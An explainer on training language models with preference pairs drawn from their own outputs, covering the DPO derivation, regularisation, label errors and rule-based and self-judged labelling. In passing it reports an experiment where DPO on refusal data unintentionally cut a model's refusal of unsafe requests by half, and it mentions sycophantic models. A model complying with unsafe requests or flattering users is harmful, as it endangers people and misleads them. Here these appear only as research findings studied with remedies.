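# Selecting preference pairs from a model's own outputs, and the regularisation this requires

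## How a model is trained on pairs of its own answers

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. In the iterative form, the model being trained also supplies the answers. It produces several for each prompt, and an automatic procedure labels them. Training then makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and the updated model produces the next batch. Developers use the method to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve mathematical reasoning.

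No person checks each label, so some of them are wrong, and training on a wrong label moves the model towards the worse answer. Regularisation limits how far a model follows its training data. Here it has to be strong enough to reduce the effect of the wrong labels, but weak enough that the model still learns from the right ones.

### One round, step by step

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of rainbows that a ten-year-old could follow. A language model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word or piece of a word and drawing one at random according to them, so the same prompt yields a different answer on each run. The model in training, seen as a probability distribution over whole answers, is called the policy. A round begins by drawing N answers, called the candidates, from the policy.

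The next step is to label the answers. For arithmetic, a fixed rule is enough, because a program can compare the final number with an answer key. A question about rainbows has no answer key, so the scores come from a reward model, a network trained to output one number for the quality of an answer, or from a judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. In self-rewarding training, the judge is the policy itself.

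Suppose N is four and the candidates score 6.1, 4.0, 7.3 and 5.2. They make six possible pairs, and the best-against-worst rule selects one for training. It takes the candidate with 7.3 as the chosen answer and the one with 4.0 as the rejected answer, and discards the other two. If all four scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair and is not used in that round.

The policy is then trained on thousands of these preference pairs, and the next round starts from the trained model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, say that each round usually uses a new share of the prompts, while Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, reused the same prompts in every round.

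The length of a round can also be chosen. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an adjustable number of training updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Training is offline, on a fixed set of answers, if the sampling model is never refreshed, and fully online if it is refreshed after every update. Iterative training in rounds lies in between, usually with a whole pass through the data before each refresh.

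### Why people do this, and where it came from

The plainest reason to use model-generated preference pairs is that they cost less than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference pair costs 1.30 to 1.55 US dollars, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. They paid between one and two cents for a pair that one openly available model wrote and another labelled. Quality is another reason. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue for letting a model score itself, partly because a reward model fitted to human preferences may stop improving at the level of the people who supplied them.

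Another reason to use fresh samples is that they contain the mistakes the policy makes now, and a policy gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would never make. A fixed dataset often holds text from other models or from an older version of the same one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists this among the proposed explanations for the lower ceiling of offline methods.

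The loop uses the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which was designed for training on a fixed set of labelled pairs, not for a loop. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to human comparisons, then trains the policy using that model's scores on answers sampled during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to avoid both the separate reward model and the sampling by training directly on the labelled pairs.

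Later in the same year, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, reintroduced sampling, this time between training runs. They trained on human preference pairs, sampled four answers to each of a set of new prompts, scored them with an external reward model, paired the best with the worst, and trained again on the old and new pairs together. They called this Iterative DPO, though their main interest was a loss of their own. Unlike in most later work, both training runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the second run used the first model's answers but not its parameters. At about the same time, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, arrived at an iterative DPO from theory. They objected that a fixed dataset leaves the policy without any planned exploration of other answers.

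### From labels to a score: the Bradley-Terry model

A label says which answer won and nothing about by how much. To learn from it, one needs an assumption about how labels arise, and DPO takes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

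$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the chance, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

### Deriving the DPO loss

We start from the older method's objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the simplest case, the reference model is a copy of the policy from before training.

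$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over answers the policy produces, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

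Writing the KL divergence out and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at its largest, zero, when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy: the reference model with every answer reweighted by its reward. Beta decides how violent the reweighting is. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by 1, then with a beta of 1 the odds between them shift by a factor of 2.7, and with a beta of 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000.

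In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The way round this is to solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. Subtract one reward from the other and $Z(x)$ disappears. What remains expresses the chance of a preference in terms of two language models and nothing else. Training then means choosing the policy that makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which for a single pair means minimising

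$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The quantity $\Delta$ is the margin. It records how much further the policy has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one, counted from the reference model. Beta times a single log-ratio, $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, is the implicit reward of an answer. It equals the reward in the derivation up to a constant for each prompt, so a DPO-trained policy can also serve as a scorer of answers to the same prompt.

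Each pair takes little computation, since it needs only four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. The reference model does not change during an ordinary run, so its two log-probabilities can be computed once and stored.

### A worked pair

Suppose beta is 0.1, a common default. Partway through training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, meaning that the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so the policy gives it about a twentieth of the probability that the reference model does. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying it by beta gives 0.5, so the preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$.

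If the label is the wrong way round, the answer marked chosen is the one at −3. With the same policy and the same two answers, the margin becomes −5, the preference probability 0.38 and the loss 0.97.

| Situation (beta 0.1) | Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy still equal to the reference model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| Label as given | 5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
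| Label reversed | −5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.062 |

The last column comes from the gradient of the loss, which determines how training moves the parameters. For each pair, a gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The weight is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair against its label. If the labels are correct, this concentrates training on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. But the loss is computed the same way whether the policy or the label is wrong, so a pair with a reversed label also gets a larger weight when the policy ranks its answers correctly. In the example, the bad pair has about 1.6 times the weight of the good one.

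### What counts as a wrong label

A label error is a preference pair whose chosen answer is worse than the rejected one. The error rate is the share of such pairs among those used in training. It can differ from how often the labeller is wrong across all candidates, because selection keeps only some of the comparisons.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the lower reward can still win, though mostly when the two rewards are close. At a reward gap of 4, it wins less than 2% of the time. A judge that misreads a question can label a pair backwards at any gap, and the plain DPO loss does not account for such errors.

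Judging which answer is in fact better requires a standard. For arithmetic, this can be an answer key. For open-ended requests, it is usually human opinion, and people often disagree. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers independently compared the same answers and agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. An error rate measured against one person's judgments therefore counts some honest disagreements as errors.

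### Four kinds of regularisation

DPO's built-in regulariser is the KL penalty, which, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, enters the loss implicitly through the reference model rather than as a separate term. Beta sets its strength. To reach a preference probability of 0.9, the policy needs a margin of about 22 when beta is 0.1 but only 4.4 when beta is 0.5, so with a larger beta the policy moves less to fit a label, whether the label is right or wrong. But beta also multiplies the gradient, as Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. At the start of training the weight on every pair is exactly half of beta, so if the learning rate is unchanged, a tiny beta can leave the policy almost where it began, even though a weaker penalty should allow more movement.

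A second device adds a term for the likelihood of the chosen answer, and it answers a peculiarity of the margin. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin as +2 and −3, hence the same loss, although in the first case the chosen answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability. Both answers can sink together so long as the rejected one sinks faster, and the probability they lose goes to other answers that nobody has labelled. The remedy that Pang and colleagues adopted is the NLL term (for negative log-likelihood):

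$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen answer and $\alpha$ is the weight of the term. The term anchors the policy to the chosen text, which protects somewhat against drift but not against label errors. If a pair's labels are reversed, the term directly raises the probability of the worse answer.

Softened labels deal with errors more squarely. Instead of treating each label as certain, the loss assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, and mixes the two cases from the worked example in that proportion:

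$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \;-\; \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The plain loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss with $\varepsilon$ is lowest where the preference probability equals $1-\varepsilon$, and beyond that point it pushes the margin back down. A related loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic curve with a fixed target margin of $1/(2\beta)$. With a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, which the pair in the worked example would already have reached.

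Finally, methods differ in their choice of reference model, the model from which the loss measures distance. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which applies the loop to models that are too eager to please, freezes the starting model as the reference. Pang and colleagues replace the reference each round with the model that the previous round produced. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes updating the reference within a run, either by blending a little of the policy into it at every step or by copying the policy over it after a set number of steps.

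The reason to update the reference model is that the penalty applies to every departure from it, including improvements, so a weak reference model can limit the result, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues. The drawback is that each update resets the penalty to zero. If an answer's log-ratio rises by 2 in each of three rounds and the reference model is updated every round, the measured log-ratio never exceeds 2, even though the answer has become about 400 times as probable as it was at the start.

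## Pairs labelled by a fixed rule

Some preference pairs can be labelled without a judge or a reward model. When a problem has a known answer, a program can check each candidate against it. If the answer is unknown, the program can count how many candidates agree. When a dataset already holds a good human answer to the prompt, that answer can be labelled as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. These rules take very little compute to apply, but each mislabels pairs under certain conditions.

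### A right answer beats a wrong one

Pang and colleagues tested this rule in 2024 with a method called Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. They trained Llama-2-70B-chat, an openly available chat model from Meta, mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 for training. In each round the policy wrote 30 solutions to every problem, including the reasoning. Solutions whose final number matched the answer key formed a winning set, and the rest formed a losing set. The researchers also added each problem's human-written solution to its winning set, so that the set was never empty.

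They then went down the two sets in parallel, pairing a winner with a loser and returning to the top of a set when it ran out, until the problem had ten pairs. If a problem had 24 correct solutions and 6 wrong ones, the ten pairs would have ten different winners, but four of the six losers would appear twice. A problem with no wrong solutions gave no pairs. After removing overlong solutions, they had about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They set beta to 0.1.

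Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. One round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, less than two ordinary rounds, so part of the gain came from drawing new samples from the improved model rather than from having more pairs.

The rule assumes that a solution with a correct final answer is better than one without. This assumption is fairly safe when the answer is a free-form number, which is hard to guess, but less safe for multiple choice. Pang and colleagues also trained on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options. A random guess is right about a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions will have reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Accuracy on the harder ARC test questions still rose from 77.8% to 86.7% in three rounds.

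A more practical limit is that every pair needs one right and one wrong solution. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the policy no longer made mistakes on many questions. To get more wrong solutions, the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in later rounds, which makes improbable words more frequent. Problems that the policy never solves lack right solutions, so they yield no pairs unless a human solution is available.

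### The NLL term

The loss in these experiments was the DPO loss plus the NLL term, which was divided by the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning and final answer. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 for the NLL term's weight $\alpha$ and settled on 1.

The DPO term matters more early in training, and the NLL term matters more later. With a beta of 0.1, the DPO term initially raises the log-probability of the chosen answer with a weight of 0.05, while the NLL term adds a weight of 0.01 for a 100-token solution. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows, reaching 0.01 at a margin of about 22, but the NLL weight stays the same. On pairs that the policy has already learned, most of the upward push on the chosen answer therefore comes from the NLL term.

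To measure the effect of the term, Pang and colleagues trained on the same first-round pairs without it.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| One round of DPO without the NLL term | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| One round of DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

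On GSM8K, combining supervised training with DPO gained 17.5 points over the untrained model, more than the 9.6 points from supervised training and the 6.2 from DPO added together. On MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, DPO alone brought no gain. A weakness of supervised training alone is that it never uses the rejected solutions. Pang and colleagues found that it raised the probability of these solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, presumably because the two share so much text.

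The log-probabilities of the chosen solutions on GSM8K rose during training when the loss included the NLL term, but without it they fell even as the margin kept growing.

### How the chosen answer can lose probability

Suppose two solutions to a word problem share their first three lines and differ only in the last. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the shared lines contribute the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel out of the margin. The DPO loss therefore does not change if those lines become less probable. Once the solutions differ, the model still computes its next-token probabilities from similar internal states, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected ending can easily lower that of the chosen one too.

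Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability, and show that it can happen with a single prompt and single-token answers. A model turns the prompt into an internal vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", a DPO step moves the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

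In a made-up example with two coordinates, let the first stand for how strongly a word negates and the second for everything else. Give "Never" the vector (4, 0), "No" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving the internal vector one unit along it changes the score of "Never" by −4, that of "No" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +4. "No" has gained on "Never", as the label required, but "Yes" has gained on both.

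Real models behave similarly. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most. The fall is not always harmful. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

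For longer answers, their analysis leads to a similarity score that anyone with access to the model can compute before training. Add up the internal vectors that the model produces at each position of the chosen answer and call the sum $H_c$. Do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_r$. The score, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

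The CHES score is high when the vectors of the rejected answer point the same way as those of the chosen one. It also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, since a longer answer adds more terms to the sum. To test the score, the researchers trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these changes. Pal and colleagues had suggested it as a warning sign in their 2024 work on DPO-Positive, a variant of the loss meant to protect the probability of the chosen answer.

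The most alarming of these experiments used the same kind of data as the loop. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from a chat model for each unsafe request in a set, marked refusals as better than compliance, and broke ties with a reward model. Because the model already refused most of the requests, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach the model to refuse, but it cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

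Adding a likelihood term for the chosen answer, much like the NLL term, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES score worked better and raised the refusal rate further. So dropping pairs of near-identical answers seems to work better than changing the loss. The right-against-wrong rule excludes some of these pairs, because it never pairs two right solutions or two wrong ones, but a right and a wrong solution from the same model can still differ in only one line.

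### The NLL term on a flawed chosen answer

The NLL term raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including mistakes. If both solutions in a pair open with the same faulty step, that step cancels out of the DPO margin, so plain DPO does not train on it, but the NLL term makes it more probable. If the pair's label is reversed, the DPO term's gradient shrinks once the policy has fitted the wrong label, while the NLL term keeps its full weight.

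That makes the term a better fit for labels from an answer key than for labels from an unreliable judge. The ARC experiment is a mild test of unreliable labels, since some of its chosen solutions were lucky guesses, and the term still added two points (84.8% against 82.8%). Nobody checked how many of the chosen solutions had faulty reasoning, so the experiment does not show how many there can be before the term stops helping.

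### Right-against-wrong training since 2024

The GSM8K scores of Pang and colleagues are now dated. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with a tenth as many parameters as their Llama-2-70B-chat, scores 81.8% before any training of this kind, slightly more than the larger model reached after four rounds. *HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 81.8% score, keeps the rule but allocates computation differently.

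They start from the idea that not every problem is worth 30 samples, or even eight. In a pilot study, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and sorted the problems by how often the model was right. They used the term "boundary problems" for those with an accuracy between 12.5% and 87.5%. Training on these alone gave a slightly better model than training on all problems, while training on only the easy ones or only the hard ones gave a much worse one. This fits the rule, which produces few or no pairs from a problem the model always or never solves.

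Sampling 100 solutions per problem takes too much compute for routine use, so HS-STaR estimates each problem's difficulty from three solutions. It combines their correctness with scores from a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. A problem counts as too easy if all three solutions are right and their average score is high, and as too hard if all three are wrong and the average is low. All other problems count as boundary problems and share the rest of the sampling budget. With 7,500 problems and an average budget of eight samples each, the total is 60,000 samples, and estimating difficulty uses 22,500 of them. If half of the problems lie on the boundary, each of those gets ten more samples from the remaining 37,500.

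HS-STaR also forms pairs differently from Pang and colleagues, who reused solutions from whichever set was smaller, the right ones or the wrong ones. HS-STaR uses each solution at most once, so the size of the smaller set limits the number of pairs. If a problem has ten right solutions and three wrong ones, HS-STaR makes three pairs, matching the three wrong solutions with the three right ones that the process reward model scored highest. This prevents a problem that the model nearly always solves from filling the training data with the same few mistakes.

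On Qwen2.5-7B, three rounds of this raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.9% to 47.5%. Ordinary DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers reached 45.7% with the same number of samples. The choice of problems explains most of the difference. Using the extra samples on the easy problems lowered the average to 44.2%, and using them on the hard ones lowered it to 42.2%. Judging difficulty by correctness alone, without the process reward model, still gave 46.8%.

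Xiong and colleagues trained with the plain DPO loss, without an NLL term, and improved every model they tried. Pang and colleagues had called the term necessary in their method, so it may be necessary only for some models and settings. Since DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in 2025, the main rival to training in rounds has been reinforcement learning in which the policy trains continuously on newly sampled and automatically checked answers. HS-STaR averaged 48.2% over six benchmarks, and a published model trained by such reinforcement learning from the same starting model averaged 48.4%.

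### The majority answer beats a minority one

Even without an answer key, a program can label pairs by comparing the candidates' answers. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight solutions to each problem and counted how many gave each final answer. The chosen solution was one with the most common answer, and the rejected solution was one with the least common answer. They discarded the problem if no answer appeared in at least half of the solutions.

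The rule assumes that wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, since a problem has many possible wrong answers and only one right one. An answer that several solutions share is therefore probably right. This works very well on grade-school problems. Two rounds raised the GSM8K accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has no chat training, from 41.2% to 63.9%. The same model reached 64.3% when trained with the answer key, by the method of Pang and colleagues. It reached only 50.1% with pairs labelled by an openly available reward model, even though that reward model had been built using the GSM8K training problems.

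Raising the number of votes required makes the labels cleaner and the dataset smaller. Prasad and colleagues measured this on MATH by checking the pairs against the answer key afterwards:

| Share of votes required | Pairs | Accuracy of chosen minus accuracy of rejected | Test accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
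| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

The untrained model scored 14.5%. Up to a threshold of 50%, better labels outweighed the loss of almost three quarters of the pairs. A threshold of 70% gave the best labels, but the 700 pairs left were apparently too few.

The method also weights each pair by the number of votes for the chosen answer minus the number for the rejected one, divided by the number of samples. With eight samples, a vote of six to one gives a weight of 0.625 and a vote of four to one gives 0.375. The weight multiplies both the DPO part of the loss and the NLL term, so a doubtful chosen answer gets less of the direct push described above. After one round, GSM8K accuracy was 61.0% with these weights and 58.5% with equal weights, and MATH accuracy was 17.4% and 15.9% respectively. Because the weighting changes both parts of the loss at once, one cannot tell how much of the gain came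 from the NLL term.

The assumption fails when the policy often makes the same mistake. On a problem that contains a trap, for example, the policy might give the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Drawing more samples then makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. The weighting does not help either, because a mistake that nearly every sample shares gets nearly the full weight. Training then makes the mistake more common, which increases the wrong answer's lead in the next vote.

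Votes also become less informative as training succeeds. The share of votes for the leading answer rose with every round, which Prasad and colleagues attribute partly to better accuracy and partly to less varied outputs. In the second round they therefore raised the threshold to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, and drew eight more solutions at a higher temperature to find some to reject. On GSM8K, the majority of eight answers from the trained model was correct 71.5% of the time after the first round and 71.1% after the second. Individual answers had become more accurate but the majority answer had not, which is what one would expect if the second round mainly taught the model to give its majority answer at the first attempt.

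Counting votes also requires final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most requests for advice. The two rules work well together when an answer key covers only some of the problems. Prasad and colleagues used the key where they had one and votes on additional problems the model had generated, and reached 66.6% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% from the key alone.

### A human-written answer beats the model's own

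Many datasets for supervised training hold one good answer per prompt. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which turns such a dataset into preference pairs. The policy generates one answer to each prompt. SPIN labels the dataset's answer as chosen and the policy's as rejected, then trains the policy with a loss of the same form as DPO's. The reference model is the one that generated the rejected answers. In the next round, the improved model generates new rejected answers.

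The SPIN experiments started with a version of Mistral-7B that had already had supervised training on UltraChat, a dataset of chat dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. Four rounds of SPIN raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further supervised training on UltraChat raised it by less than one point. Despite the rule's name, the chosen answers came from OpenAI's models, which were used to generate the UltraChat dialogues, rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can improve by preferring a stronger model's answers to its own.

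The rule assumes that the answer in the dataset is better than the policy's answer for every prompt. This becomes less true the better the training works. Chen and colleagues derived what one round does if training finds the exact minimum of the loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round, and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the dataset's answers come from. The formula makes an answer more probable if it is more likely under $p_{\text{data}}$ than under $\pi_t$, regardless of its quality. Training stops changing the model only when the two distributions are equal. The dataset therefore limits how good the model can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

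Beta controls the size of the step. If an answer is twice as probable under the data distribution as under the policy, a beta of 1 doubles its probability, and the policy matches the data after one round. With a beta of 2, the factor is 1.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so the policy moves only part of the way. With a beta of 0.1, the factor is about 1,000, and the policy far overshoots the data distribution. Real training stops long before the exact minimum, but the formula supports Chen and colleagues' advice to raise beta as the policy gets close to the data.

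Two years later, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, pointed out that for a nontrivial share of prompts the dataset's answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse. The label is then arbitrary or wrong, and nothing in the loss detects this. The loss can still fall, because the two answers come from different sources and any consistent difference between those sources, such as length or a favourite opening phrase, will separate them.

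Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that if the policy writes exactly the answer in the dataset, the margin is zero whatever the policy's parameters are, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the pair provides no gradient. When they ran SPIN for five rounds on a model of the same family as the one Chen and colleagues used, the average over ten benchmarks went from 38.6 to 40.1, 39.8, 41.1, 40.9 and 40.6. Within that average, the score for following formatting instructions rose from 2.8 to 22.9, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56.9 to 53.6.

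The remedy adds a third answer to each prompt, written by the model before any of this training. The loss then favours making the dataset's answer more probable than the current model's, and the current model's answer more probable than the original model's. The second comparison still provides a signal when the first no longer does, but it assumes that every round has improved the model. The new loss also drops the reference model and compares plain log-probabilities, because under SPIN nearly half of the dataset's answers had a higher implicit reward than the model's answers but a lower probability. With both changes, the average rose in every round, reaching 43.5 after the fifth.

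Other repairs change how the loss treats the two answers. *SPACE* (2025) replaces the gap between them with noise contrastive estimation, which trains a model to classify each example separately as real or generated, and proves that this converges stably to the data distribution. Li and colleagues give the implicit reward a fixed target, positive for the dataset's answer and negative for the model's. The loss stops changing the reward once it reaches its target, much as IPO does with the margin, which limits the damage a mislabelled pair can do.

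In tests on newer models, SPIN did about as well as ordinary supervised training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on 50,000 UltraChat examples. Its average score over their four benchmarks was 63.2 before training, 64.9 after supervised training, 64.8 after three rounds of SPIN and 66.7 after three rounds with fixed targets. On the larger Qwen3-14B, SPIN and supervised training were again level, at 73.3 or 73.4, up from 72.9 before training. Li and colleagues were proposing a competitor to SPIN, but SPIN's small gains fit the idea of a ceiling, since a stronger model has less to gain from the same answers. Chen and colleagues suggest getting past the ceiling by using a target that changes during training instead of a fixed set of answers.

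## Pairs scored by the model itself

Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key, no final answer that could be chosen by majority vote across samples, and no good answer in a dataset. The policy can still provide preference pairs for them by scoring its own candidates. We can prompt it to act as a judge or, after a round of DPO, compute its implicit reward. Both scores change as the policy changes, so training may make them better or worse.

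### Two ways to get a score

To use the policy as a judge, a program puts the request and one candidate into a new prompt with a grading rubric, and asks for a short justification and a score. It then extracts the score from the reply. Because the model samples its reply, the same candidate may get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next, so researchers usually average several scores.

The implicit reward, beta times a candidate's log-ratio, needs no rubric or new text. With a beta of 0.1, candidates with log-ratios of +12 and +5 get rewards of 1.2 and 0.5. In effect, the reward measures how much earlier training raised the probability of each answer.

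Implicit rewards take less compute than a judge's scores, since each candidate needs only one pass through each of the two models. They are also continuous, so they almost never tie, while a judge with a five-point scale often gives several candidates the same score. But developers can write what they want into a judge's rubric, whereas an implicit reward can only reflect the preferences that earlier training instilled.

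### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues tested judge prompting in January 2024 on Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta. They first gave it supervised training on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people also ranked the answers, and on 1,630 examples of judging. They made the judging examples by having a model grade the ranked answers and keeping the gradings that agreed with the human order, so human preferences shaped the judge before the loop began.

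The rubric adds up to five points. An answer earns a point for each of the following:

- being relevant to the request
- covering a substantial part of it
- answering its basic elements in a useful way
- being well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective
- being tailored to the request and showing expert knowledge

Another model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. The policy wrote four candidates for each prompt and scored each candidate three times. Yuan and colleagues averaged the three scores, applied the best-against-worst rule, and discarded prompts whose highest and lowest averages were equal. This gave 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts in the first round and 6,942 from about 15,000 in the second. The share of prompts that yielded a pair fell from 79% to 46%, presumably because ties became more common. Beta was 0.1 in both rounds.

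The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each request with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Mean answer length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
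| After one round of DPO | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

One more round raised the win rate by 2.5 points to 22.97%, about half the gain of each of the two previous rounds. Yuan and colleagues call this round the fourth iteration because they count the supervised training as the first.

The judge improved too, although none of the new pairs contained examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including those in the rubric. But the loop added only three points of agreement, while the supervised judging examples had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. Without those examples, the scores bunched around 4, and two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs.

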